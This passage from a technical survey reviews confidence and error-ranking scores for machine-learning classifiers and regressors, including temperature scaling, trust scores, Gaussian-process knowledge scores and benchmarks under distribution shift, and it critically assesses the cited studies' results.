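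probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum over all classes j of e^(zⱼ/T))

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two classes, the top probability depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so dividing every difference by T keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence. With three or more classes, the top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes, so the order can change, as this example from Rabanser and Papernot shows.

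| Case | Raw outputs | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the first case, two competing classes have moderately high probabilities, and both probabilities increase when the temperature T rises. In the second, the main competing class is already nearly as probable as the top class, so its probability can increase only a little. The confidence ranking of the two cases reverses at a temperature of about 1.7.

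Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two cases have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. This isn't quite convincing, since the order in the example stays reversed at every temperature above 1.7. Their measurements are better evidence, as temperature scaling changed the gap by no more than 0.001 in the three networks tested on StanfordCars and the small one tested on CIFAR-100.

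Earlier studies seem to conflict on whether calibration helps a model decline. Rabanser and Papernot cite Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that calibration can make declining less effective, and Galil and colleagues (2023), who found that temperature scaling can improve it. They attribute the disagreement to differences between calibration methods. Temperature scaling can improve the ranking by reordering a few cases, while some other methods make the ranking worse. They also cite Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), who found that histogram binning consistently lowered the AUROC.

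Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's predictions that were right. In the ten-digit example, the five highest-scoring cases would all get 0.8 and the five lowest would get 0.6. The ECE on those cases would fall to zero, but the AUROC would drop from 0.76 to 0.62 because the scores would no longer rank cases within the same bin.

A better ranking requires information that the top class probability leaves out. To test for such information, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict from a classifier's internal features whether the classifier would be wrong. On CIFAR-10 this added almost nothing. On CIFAR-100 it clearly improved on the top class probability, but not on the ensemble or self-adaptive training. On StanfordCars it improved little on the ensemble but more on the other methods. The comparison used squared error, which also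 rewards better calibration. But the improvement remained after temperature scaling, so calibration probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

*When should we trust the annotation?* tests a model that identifies molecules, a much harder task than sorting photographs. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and measures their masses. The model uses these masses to predict a "fingerprint" of 4,096 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the molecule contains a particular structure. It then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how closely they match the fingerprint. An ensemble of five networks ranked the right molecule first for 13% of the 17,556 test spectra and in the top 20 for 48%.

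The table gives the relative area for six scores.

| Score | Right molecule first | Right molecule in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty about the candidates | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Probability of the top candidate | 0.366 | 0.498 |
| Disagreement among the networks about the candidates | 0.438 | 0.485 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.390 |
| Total uncertainty about the fingerprint | 0.917 | 0.911 |
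| Distance to the nearest training spectra | 0.985 | 0.929 |

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly over many options. It was the best of the six on both tasks. On the first task, though, it was only slightly better than the top candidate's probability, and the order reversed with a different type of network. Disagreement alone did worse than total uncertainty, probably because networks can agree that two candidates are equally likely.

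For the top 20, counting the candidates worked better than using the top candidate's probability. A long list makes the task harder whatever the model predicts. The best score for this task, at about 0.32, measured how much the leading candidates' ranks varied across the five networks.

The two scores at the bottom of the table were close to random. A model can be sure of a fingerprint that fits several similar molecules equally well, or unsure of one that still fits only one candidate. When the study judged the model on the accuracy of the fingerprint itself, fingerprint uncertainty did become informative. The failure of the distance score has a different explanation. The network learned to arrange spectra for matching them with molecules, and nothing in that training puts the difficult ones far from the rest. (The trust score compares distances to two classes, so this result doesn't rule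 it out.)

### Finding blood vessels in photographs of the eye

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested confidence scores for a model that labels each pixel in a photograph of the retina as blood vessel or background. Three methods of producing several predictions gave almost equally good vessel maps but differed in how well they ranked errors.

| Source of the score | AUROC for errors | Seconds per image |
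|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation (6 flips and rotations) | 0.881 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.833 | 3.90 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (30 runs) | 0.722 | 2.65 |

When Maganti set aside the most uncertain 25% of pixels in each image, the error rate on the rest fell from 6.4% to 1.3% with test-time augmentation, and from 6.6% to 3.8% with dropout. Maganti's explanation is that most errors occur at vessel edges and in thin vessels, where rotating the image is likely to change the prediction.

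The size of that advantage is doubtful because the test set has only 20 images and another table in the same paper gives dropout an AUROC of 0.838 for the same number of runs. Maganti also lists the single network at 0.500, the value for random scores, apparently without testing the simplest score, the network's own class probabilities.

Those probabilities likely contain useful information. Maganti also tried multiplying the dropout score by how close the predicted probability was to 50%. Setting aside 33% of pixels using the dropout score alone cut the error rate on the rest by 27%, while setting aside 11% using the combined score cut it by 49%.

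Temperature scaling didn't help here either. It left the AUROC unchanged and raised the ECE slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043 for dropout and to 0.039 for test-time augmentation. Maganti overstates the case in concluding that calibration and deferral have conflicting aims, with calibration needing errors spread evenly over the scores and deferral needing them concentrated among the low ones. Calibration requires only that errors be as common as the scores imply. If 99% of the predictions scored 0.99 are right and 55% of those scored 0.55 are right, the model is well calibrated and its errors are concentrated among the low scores.

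All these figures count every pixel equally. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) warns that accuracy is often a poor measure for such tasks and for data in which one class is rare. Vessels typically take up 10–15% of a retinal image, so a model that labelled everything as background would be right on at least 85% of pixels. Maganti regards missed thin vessels as the most dangerous errors in screening. When the model confidently labels a thin vessel as background, its pixels get low uncertainty and the system accepts them without review.

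## Trust scores and knowledge scores: comparing a case with the training data

The scores in the previous section come from the model itself. A network that has learned the wrong boundary between two digits can assign 99% probability to a prediction on the wrong side of it, and if five networks learn the same wrong boundary, their average probability will be just as high. Comparing a new case with the training data provides another check. The trust score is low when the training examples most like the case have a different label from the predicted one, and the knowledge score is low when no training example is much like it. Either is a reason to have less confidence in the prediction.

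### The trust score in two steps

Jiang and colleagues first drop the training examples in the sparsest regions of each class. The program measures the distance from each training example to its tenth nearest neighbour of the same class, then removes the fraction α with the largest distances. The engineer tunes α on the training data.

This step protects the score from mislabelled examples. Suppose someone has recorded a handwritten 4 as a 9. It lies among the 4s, far from most 9s, so the program probably removes it. If it stayed, a neat new 4 might be at distance 0.5 from the mislabelled 4 and at distance 1 from the nearest correctly labelled 4, and the prediction "4" would look doubtful. But the same step can remove valid examples of a rare style. If only a few writers put a bar through their 7s, the tenth nearest neighbour of each barred 7 is an ordinary 7 some distance away, and the program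 may remove all the barred ones.

The second step compares the new case with the examples that remain:

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining example. Here are four invented images that the model labels as 4.

| Image | Distance to the 4s | Distance to the nearest other digit | Trust score |
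|---|---|---|---|
| Neat 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Image closer to the 9s | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squashed insect | 20 | 60 | 3 |

The scrawl's score of 0.5 is a warning, because a program that copied the label of the nearest example would have answered 9. The insect's score of 3 is misleading. The insect is unlike any digit in the training data, and its score is high only because it is closer to the 4s than to any other digit. With a threshold of 2, the system would decline the scrawl and accept the insect. A separate limit on the distance to the predicted class would make the system decline the insect too.

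Trust scores start at zero and have no upper limit, so they aren't probabilities. The threshold for deferring therefore has to be set using tuning data rather than Chow's rule.

The score also depends on how the engineer measures distance. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for software that implements the method, warns that it may not suit data whose features have very different scales. Suppose the model labels a $500 payment at 3 a.m. as genuine. The nearest genuine payment was also $500 but at 3 p.m., 12 hours away, and the nearest fraud was $520 at 3 a.m. If the program counts a dollar the same as an hour, the genuine payment is 12 units away and the fraud is 20, so the trust score is 20/12, or about 1.7. If it measures amounts in hundreds of dollars, the fraud is only 0.2 units away and the score is about 0.02. Engineers therefore usually rescale the features first, though this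 requires them to judge how many dollars matter as much as an hour. For images, Seldon recommends reducing the number of dimensions before measuring distances.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the trust score shows whether a prediction matches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. This is the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class and so makes as few errors as the data allow. The main condition is that when a case is much closer to the dense region of one class than to that of another, the closer class is also the more probable one. "Much closer" means that the ratio of the two distances is below 1 − γ, where γ is a margin between 0 and 1. If there are enough examples to locate the dense regions exactly, then

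- a trust score below 1 − γ means that the prediction differs from the best classifier's
- a trust score above 1/(1 − γ) means that the two predictions are the same

With γ = 0.2, for example, the limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem doesn't cover scores between them. Limited data widen this gap. If the estimated regions may be off by 0.1, the lower limit for the image at distances 2 and 1 falls from 0.8 to about 0.73.

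Even the best possible classifier can be wrong. Suppose one in ten small payments at a shop is fraudulent and looks just like the genuine ones. The best classifier labels all these payments as genuine. If the filtering step has removed the few thinly spread frauds, the payments get high trust scores although 10% of the predictions are wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers unreasonable predictions and does not guarantee that the score can predict errors.

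The theorem doesn't help with the insect either. It assumes that anything much closer to the 4s than to the other digits is more likely to be a 4, however far away it is. Even the best classifier has to choose one of the ten digits, so a model that agreed with it would still be wrong.

The theorem also needs a lot of data when cases vary in many ways. One term in the bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Halving this term takes 16 times as many examples if d is 2, but about a million times as many if d is 10. But d can be much smaller than the number of measurements. An image of a digit may have hundreds of pixels but differ from other images of the same digit mainly in slant, thickness and a few similar respects.

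### The 2018 experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested the trust score on five small data sets from the public UCI repository, using neural networks, logistic regression and random forests. For each score they compared, they measured how often the model was right on the highest-scoring cases and wrong on the lowest-scoring ones. The trust score consistently did better than the model's own confidence on both measures. It also did better than the ratio of the distances to the two closest classes, which doesn't depend on the model's prediction.

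The trust score's advantage over the network's own confidence shrank, but did not disappear, as the network improved with longer training on a small set of digits.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Consider a yes-or-no question, and suppose that copying the nearest example's label gives the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the model's errors. If the model is also right 80% of the time, the two disagree on 32% of cases, and the model is wrong on half of those. If the model is right 95% of the time, they disagree on 23% of cases, but the model is wrong on only 17% of those, so most of the warnings are false alarms.

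The trust score performed less well on images. The networks were 99.1% accurate on MNIST (handwritten digits), 95.5% on SVHN (house numbers), 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues skipped the filtering step to save time and measured distances between the networks' internal features instead of between pixels. They concluded that the trust score might bring little or no improvement on such data, and they described the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. The CIFAR-100 network was the least accurate of the four, so high accuracy can't be the only reason the score was weaker on images.

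### Later tests of the trust score

A larger test did not reproduce the trust score's advantage on small data sets. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, compared eight scores for neural networks on 125 UCI data sets and ranked them from 1 (best) to 8 on each. The trust score had an average rank of 3.92 at finding errors, behind the top class probability at 2.93. It was also the most erratic of the eight, ranking first on several data sets and last on others, and data set size didn't predict which.

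RED, Qiu and Miikkulainen's own score, had the best average rank, 1.39. But the trust score was significantly better than RED on 16 data sets, while the top class probability never was. The training examples therefore sometimes contain information about errors that the other scores don't capture.

In the same paper, the trust score detected errors on images slightly better than the top class probability did. The comparison used average precision, which is high when real errors come first in the list of suspicious cases. On CIFAR-10, the trust score raised it from 47.1% to 48.8% for one network and from 48.8% to 51.2% for another. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 71.8% to 72.6%. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that the trust score did better than in some earlier work because they measured distances between the networks' raw outputs, which are only 10 or 100 numbers per image. But Jiang and colleagues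 had also tried the raw outputs and saw little difference between layers, so this may not be the whole explanation.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on six sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the softmax probability of the predicted class. The trust score did well on four of the sets but much worse than the softmax probability on kidney cells and on chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia. In plots of the networks' internal features, the classes were less clearly separated in those two sets than in the others. This fits the theorem, which requires the closer class to be the more probable one.

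The comparison between classes seems to matter more than the distance. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a simpler score on CIFAR-10, the distance from an image's internal features to the centre of the predicted class. Misclassified images were further from the centre on average, but the AUROC was only 0.82, compared with 0.92 for the top class probability. The 5,000 images with the best scores included 48 errors when ranked by distance and 8 when ranked by top class probability. Ranking by a combination of the distance, the top class probability and another softmax score gave 34 errors, so adding the distance made the ranking worse. These results come from a single training run of one network, but they agree with the test on molecules in the previous section, where distance to the nearest training spectra ranked errors almost at random.

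The trust score has had some success when combined with a model's own confidence. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) used both scores to produce a list of possible labels for each image. The usual method produces lists that contain the right label 90% of the time overall, but much less often when the model is confidently wrong. Kaur and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by the model's confidence and by how highly it had ranked the true label. Within each group, they compared the share of lists containing the right label with the 90% target. The average gap was 33 percentage points with the usual method and 24 with theirs, but the average list grew from 4 labels to 22. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, the gap fell from 26 points to 22, while the average list grew only from 14 labels to 16. Because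 the method uses both scores, some of the improvement may come from the confidence score.

On this evidence, the top class probability is still the better default. The trust score is most worth testing when each case has few measurements and the classes are clearly separated. Results on the tuning data will show whether it helps.

### Measuring distance to past errors

A related approach compares a new case with training cases on which the model was right or wrong. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. It implies that the best possible score is the ratio of how common a case is among the model's right predictions to how common it is among its wrong ones. To approximate this ratio, one of their scores uses distances:

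score = log (distance to nearby wrongly classified cases / distance to nearby rightly classified cases)

This score averages the logarithms of the distances to several neighbours. It has the same form as the trust score but groups the training cases by whether the model predicted them correctly, instead of by class.

They tested it on two image models, CLIP and EVA, and on a language model that rates product reviews. CLIP learned from captioned pictures and classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, while EVA learned from labelled images. The table gives the relative area from the previous section, which is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one.

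| Score | CLIP on ImageNet | EVA on ImageNet | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.542 | 0.256 | 0.368 |
| Distance to nearby training cases | 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.686 |
| Distances to wrong and right cases | 0.230 | 0.187 | 0.374 |
| Gap between the two highest raw outputs | 0.246 | 0.161 | 0.376 |
| Last two combined | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.358 |

Plain distance was the worst score in all three tests, and adding information about where the model had erred improved it greatly. But the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs, which needs no training data, did about as well as the improved score or better on its own. Combining the gap with the distances helped clearly for CLIP, slightly for the reviews and almost not at all for EVA.

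*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) offers a version for random forests. The score is the proportion of training cases near the new one that the forest classified correctly, with the nearest cases given the most weight. It is between 0 and 1.

All these methods need examples of errors. A large network may classify every training case correctly, which leaves no misclassified cases to measure distances to. Qiu and Miikkulainen note the same limitation in RED and suggest setting aside some data that includes at least one error.

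### Gaussian process regression

The knowledge score was made for regression. Most regression models give a single number, but Gaussian process regression also gives a variance, which measures how far the true value may be from the prediction.

Suppose we want to predict a city's electricity demand from the temperature. Before seeing any data, we don't know the demand at 30°C or at 31°C, but we expect the two to be close. A Gaussian process expresses such expectations for all temperatures at once. *Provable and scalable quantum Gaussian processes for quantum learning* (2026) defines it as a collection of random variables, one for each input, where any finite set of them has a joint normal distribution.

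A function called the kernel sets how closely the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = v × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where v is the prior variance, meaning the variance before there are any data, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. If v is 1, the kernel gives a similarity between 0 and 1. With ℓ at 5 degrees, two temperatures have a similarity of 0.5 when they are about 6 degrees apart and 0.1 when they are about 11 degrees apart.

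Now suppose we measure demand once, at 30°C, and get the value y. Any measurement includes some noise, with variance σ². For a new temperature whose similarity to 30°C is s,

prediction = s × y / (1 + σ²)

remaining variance = 1 − s² / (1 + σ²)

Close to 30°C, the prediction is near y and the variance is small. Far from 30°C, s approaches 0, so the prediction returns to the prior average of zero and the variance returns to 1.

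With many measurements, the formulas use matrices:

prediction = **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**y**

remaining variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input, **K** contains those between every pair of training inputs, **y** lists the measured values, and **I** is the identity matrix. The inverse accounts for overlap among the training inputs, so ten measurements at nearly the same temperature don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

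### The knowledge score

Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, define the score as the share of the prior variance that the data have removed:

knowledge score = (prior variance − remaining variance) / prior variance

The prior variance is k(x, x). Substituting the formula for the remaining variance cancels one k(x, x) in the numerator and leaves

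knowledge score = **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k** / k(x, x)

For a Gaussian process this is always between 0 and 1. In other kinds of model it can be negative, because new data can make a prediction more uncertain.

The next table shows the calculation for a single measurement at 30°C, with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a measured demand of 2 units above average.

| Similarity to 30°C | Prediction | Remaining variance | Knowledge score |
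|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same temperature) | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The score is 1/1.1, or 0.91, at the measured temperature. Noise in the measurement keeps it below 1. Where the similarity is 0.5, the score is 0.25/1.1, or 0.23. The score falls faster than the prediction because it depends on the square of the similarity.

How much a second measurement raises a knowledge score depends mostly on where it is taken. If a temperature has a similarity of 0.5 to 30°C, and demand has been measured once at 30°C, measuring there again raises the temperature's knowledge score only from 0.23 to 0.24. Measuring equally far away on the other side of the temperature instead raises the score to 0.43. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to judge how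 informative a measurement would be before anyone takes it.

One reason Butler and colleagues give for the score is that engineers find it hard to say when a prediction's range is too wide, especially in arbitrary units. The knowledge score has no units, so a threshold of 0.5 means the same for megawatts as for heartbeats. But when the prior variance is equal everywhere, as with the kernel above, the score ranks cases in the same order as the remaining variance, so at any given coverage a system declines the same cases whichever measure it uses.

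### Anomalies, electricity and fetal heart rates

Butler and colleagues demonstrated the score in three settings. The first was detecting anomalies in simulated data. They trained a model on 50 points with inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on 1,000 points, some of which had inputs above 1. A common rule calls a measurement anomalous if it is more than three standard deviations from the prediction. Far from the training data, this rule misses many anomalies because the standard deviation is large. With the variances in the table above, the limit is 1.3 units from the prediction at 30°C, but 3.1 units at a temperature with no similar measurements.

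The system therefore labeled a point "unknown" if its knowledge score was below a threshold. On the remaining points, the detector was considerably better at separating anomalies from normal measurements.

For electricity, Butler and colleagues averaged the consumption of 370 Portuguese households, trained a model on the first 1,000 readings and forecast the following days. Their kernel combined a repeating pattern with a gradual loss of similarity over time. The forecast became less accurate from day to day, and the knowledge score fell too. They concluded that the forecast was useful for only a few days, but called the exact cut-off a heuristic choice.

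The third demonstration used a recording of a fetus's heart rate, chosen at random from 552 made at a hospital in Brno. These recordings have gaps when the mother or fetus moves or a sensor slips. Analysts often fill in short gaps and delete long ones, but there is no agreed cutoff between the two. Here the knowledge score fell slightly in short gaps and much further in long ones, so Butler and colleagues suggest filling in only the gaps where the drop is small.

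Only the simulated test measures how accuracy changes when the system declines low-scoring cases. In the other two, the kernel makes the score fall with distance from the data, and would do so even if the predictions stayed accurate. Butler and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work, though they suggest picking one that makes the detector good enough on training data. They also leave open how closely the score is related to performance on particular tasks. The first premise is about that relation, so it is still largely untested for the knowledge score.

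### What the knowledge score leaves out

The formula for the knowledge score doesn't contain **y**, the measured values. As *ActiveCQ* (2025) notes in a proof about choosing data, the variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the observations are, not on their values. This holds as long as the kernel and the noise variance stay fixed.

Contradictory data can therefore get as high a score as consistent data. Suppose we measure demand on two days at 30°C and get 2 both times. The prediction for a third such day is 1.9, and the knowledge score is 0.95. If the two measurements were 7 and −3, the prediction and the score would be the same. But with a noise variance of 0.1, measurements on two days at the same temperature should hardly ever differ by more than 1 or 2 units, so a difference of 10 means something is clearly wrong with the model.

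Engineers usually fit the kernel and the noise variance to the measured values, and contradictory data then affect the score. If fitting raised the noise variance to 25, the score would drop from 0.95 to 0.07. But the standard model has one noise variance for all inputs. If demand is predictable on cool days and erratic on hot ones, the fitted variance falls somewhere in between, and the score can't show that predictions for hot days are worse.

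The kernel's length also has a large effect. With one measurement and a length of 5 degrees, the knowledge score was 0.23 at a point about 6 degrees from the measurement. With the same measurement and a length of 10 degrees, it would be 0.64.

A high score also doesn't mean the next outcome will be close to the prediction. Suppose the noise variance is 4 and we have 100 measurements at the same temperature. The knowledge score is 0.96, because we know the average demand at that temperature well. But demand on any one day still has a standard deviation of about 2 units, twice the standard deviation we assumed for the average before collecting any data. In the terms of the first section, the knowledge score measures epistemic uncertainty and leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, so it would be high for a fair coin we had tossed many times, even though we couldn't predict the next toss.

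The inputs may also omit something important. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes a factory model that predicts the gain of light-sensitive transistors from their production recipe. The model converts its Gaussian process's uncertainty into three levels of trust for engineers. Trust is high if the uncertainty is at most 1.2 times a reference value and low if it is above 1.5 times. On whole production batches missing from its training data, the model did worse than a constant guess at the average. Batches differed for reasons beyond the recipe, so a new batch with a familiar recipe could get a high level of trust and a poor prediction.

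RED, the score that ranked best on the 125 data sets, uses outcomes by training a Gaussian process to predict a classifier's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its top class probability. It adds this predicted difference to the top class probability as a correction. Suppose the classifier gave a probability of 0.90 to a wrong prediction, a difference of −0.9. For a new case with a similarity of 0.5 to that one, and with the same variances as before, the correction is −0.9 × 0.5/1.1, or −0.41. A top class probability of 0.90 then becomes a score of 0.49. If the earlier prediction had been right, the new score would be 0.95. For a case far from all training cases, the correction fades to zero and the score is the original probability.

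RED also produces a variance, which, like the knowledge score, depends only on the inputs and the classifier's outputs. When Qiu and Miikkulainen added artificial inputs unlike the training data, this variance identified them better than the corrected score did on 100 of the 125 data sets. They used the corrected score for ordinary errors, so a system may need both numbers.

### Distance-aware neural networks

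An ordinary network can place an unfamiliar image right next to a known class in its internal features, and then even a good distance measure won't detect it. Distance-aware networks are trained to prevent this. One of them, DUQ, learns a centre for each class and bases its confidence on a case's distance from the nearest centre. The insect should get a low score because it is far from every centre, and so should a scrawl halfway between the 4s and the 9s.

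Engineers can add a trust score to a classifier that is already trained, but each prediction then requires a search through the stored examples. DUQ avoids this search but requires special training.

In the tests by Bernhardt and colleagues, DUQ didn't consistently find errors better than the ordinary softmax probability. It also made worse predictions on two of the six data sets, although the researchers had tried to tune its settings. On breast ultrasound scans, its accuracy was 56%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. On photographs of the retina, its AUROC for detecting disease was 0.73, compared with 0.90. Earlier work had found DUQ good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that this ability doesn't necessarily help a method find errors on familiar inputs, and that researchers should test the two separately.

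## Unfamiliar cases and changed conditions

Most of the tests so far used new cases from the same source as the training data. Once a model is in use, the cases it receives may start to differ from those used to train and tune it, a change researchers call distribution shift. The second premise of the argument for deferral is that trust scores still rank errors low when this happens.

### New inputs, new equipment and new outcomes

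The simplest change is a new kind of input, such as the insect on the envelope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a photograph of an airplane. Neither of its two answers can be right, so the system can avoid an error only by declining. If the photograph instead shows an unfamiliar breed of dog, the right answer is "dog", and the model may still give it.

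Familiar cases can also look different because the equipment has changed. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) mentions a software update on a CT scanner. The patients and their diseases stay the same, but the images change, and the model may misread them. Moving a model to a hospital with a different scanner can have the same effect.

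Finally, the probability of an outcome can change even when the input stays the same. Suppose 99% of late-night payments of $20 to a certain online shop have been genuine. Then a gang starts testing stolen cards there with payments of the same size at the same hour, until 30% of these payments are fraudulent. The model still gives each payment a 99% chance of being genuine. The trust score and the knowledge score also stay the same, because they compare the payment with the same training data. No score that depends only on the payment and the existing model can reveal the change. The bank can discover it only from outcomes, such as customers' complaints, or from people who have other information. Lundström and Lindvall suggest recording how often specialists overrule the model, since a change in that rate can indicate any kind of shift.

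### Detecting unfamiliar cases and detecting errors

An unfamiliar case may be easier to predict than a familiar one. Suppose a model reads 100 handwritten digits, ten of them in a foreign style that was missing from its training data.

| | Read correctly | Misread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar style | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a model misreads ten of 100 digits, and ten of the 100 are in an unfamiliar foreign style, including two of the misread ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar digits would flag the ten in the foreign style but catch only two of the ten errors. If the model declined to read the flagged digits, its error rate on the other 90 would be 8.9%, hardly better than the 10% without declining. A perfect detector of errors would flag the ten misread digits but miss eight of the ten unfamiliar ones. Each detector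 has an AUROC of 1 on its own task and 0.56 on the other.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticise much of the research on unfamiliar inputs for confusing the detection of such inputs with the detection of a classifier's errors. The stated purpose of many papers is to detect errors, but they test whether a score can tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A score can do well on this test by accepting familiar images, even those the classifier gets wrong. The test also requires someone to decide how different an image must be to count as unfamiliar, and there is no clear answer for a slightly blurred photograph.

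Scores from a classifier can also be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, a task that did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they tested it on dogs, a score based on distances between the network's internal features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

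In networks trained on many more classes, Li and colleagues used only the most informative features and raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and features that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others.

### The 2022 benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues tested 13 scores on six sets of images, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. They counted the classifier's actual errors and covered several kinds of shift. No published alternative beat the top class probability across the whole range of tests. Under shift, scores meant to measure epistemic uncertainty had no clear advantage over those meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

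The tissue slides show what can happen at a new hospital. The table gives a small network's area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better).

| Score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Average top class probability with dropout | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Second network trained to estimate confidence | 0.005 | 0.132 |
| Extra output trained for declining | 0.004 | 0.218 |

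All four areas grew at least 14-fold, partly because accuracy fell. The score that did best at the familiar hospitals did worst at the new one. The second network had the smallest area at the new hospital, but on wildlife photographs its area was more than twice that of the top class probability.

The next table compares the top class probability with a distance from the training classes. The model is a vision transformer (a type of network) previously trained on a large collection of other images.

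| Test images | Top class probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, unchanged | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 with noise, blur and other corruptions | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unfamiliar members of known groups | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The last three rows test new classes. Their areas are large mainly because every image from a new class counts as an error, so areas should only be compared within a row. The distance score did better on two of these three tests and worse on all the other tests. An organisation that expects many new kinds of input might therefore want a distance score, but one that expects blurred images or new equipment probably wouldn't.

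Some comparisons may have underrated the top class probability because of rounding. When a network is very confident, the computer may round the probability to exactly 1, so many predictions share the highest score. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.86 with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their benchmark.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

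Newer studies still find no score best everywhere. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) attributes the unstable rankings to differences in how networks arrange their internal features and in how severe the shift is. It proposes measuring that arrangement and using it to predict a shortlist of suitable scores for each new network.

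Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared their own score, CANARY, with 19 others on five networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They tested each network under 77 changed conditions, for a total of 385 tests. Of these conditions, 75 were artificial corruptions, and the other two were a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers and a set of artistic renditions, such as drawings. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors on three of the networks.

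| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Distance to the training classes | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The trust score was one of the best distance-based scores, but it matched or beat the top class probability in only 17 of the 385 tests. In the worst test, its AUROC was 0.13 lower.

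CANARY uses distance only to adjust the top class probability. Shin and Kim argue that ordinary distances mostly repeat what the class probability already contains. CANARY therefore removes the directions in which the network's internal features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image among those that the network correctly placed in the predicted class. It then combines two percentiles:

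score = w × ln(percentile of the class probability) + (1 − w) × ln(percentile of typicality)

Each percentile compares the image with correctly classified tuning images, and a short distance counts as typical. The weight w was between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the network.

Suppose w is 0.9. An image at percentile 0.5 on both measures scores −0.69. Another has a higher class probability, at percentile 0.6, but is very atypical of its predicted class, at percentile 0.01. It scores −0.92, so the system would decline it first.

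CANARY matched or beat the top class probability in 379 of the 385 tests, and its largest shortfall was 0.0002. The average gain was small, from 0.001 for ViT-B/16 to 0.009 for EfficientNet-B4, and was larger where the class probability was worse at ranking errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method can't flag an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

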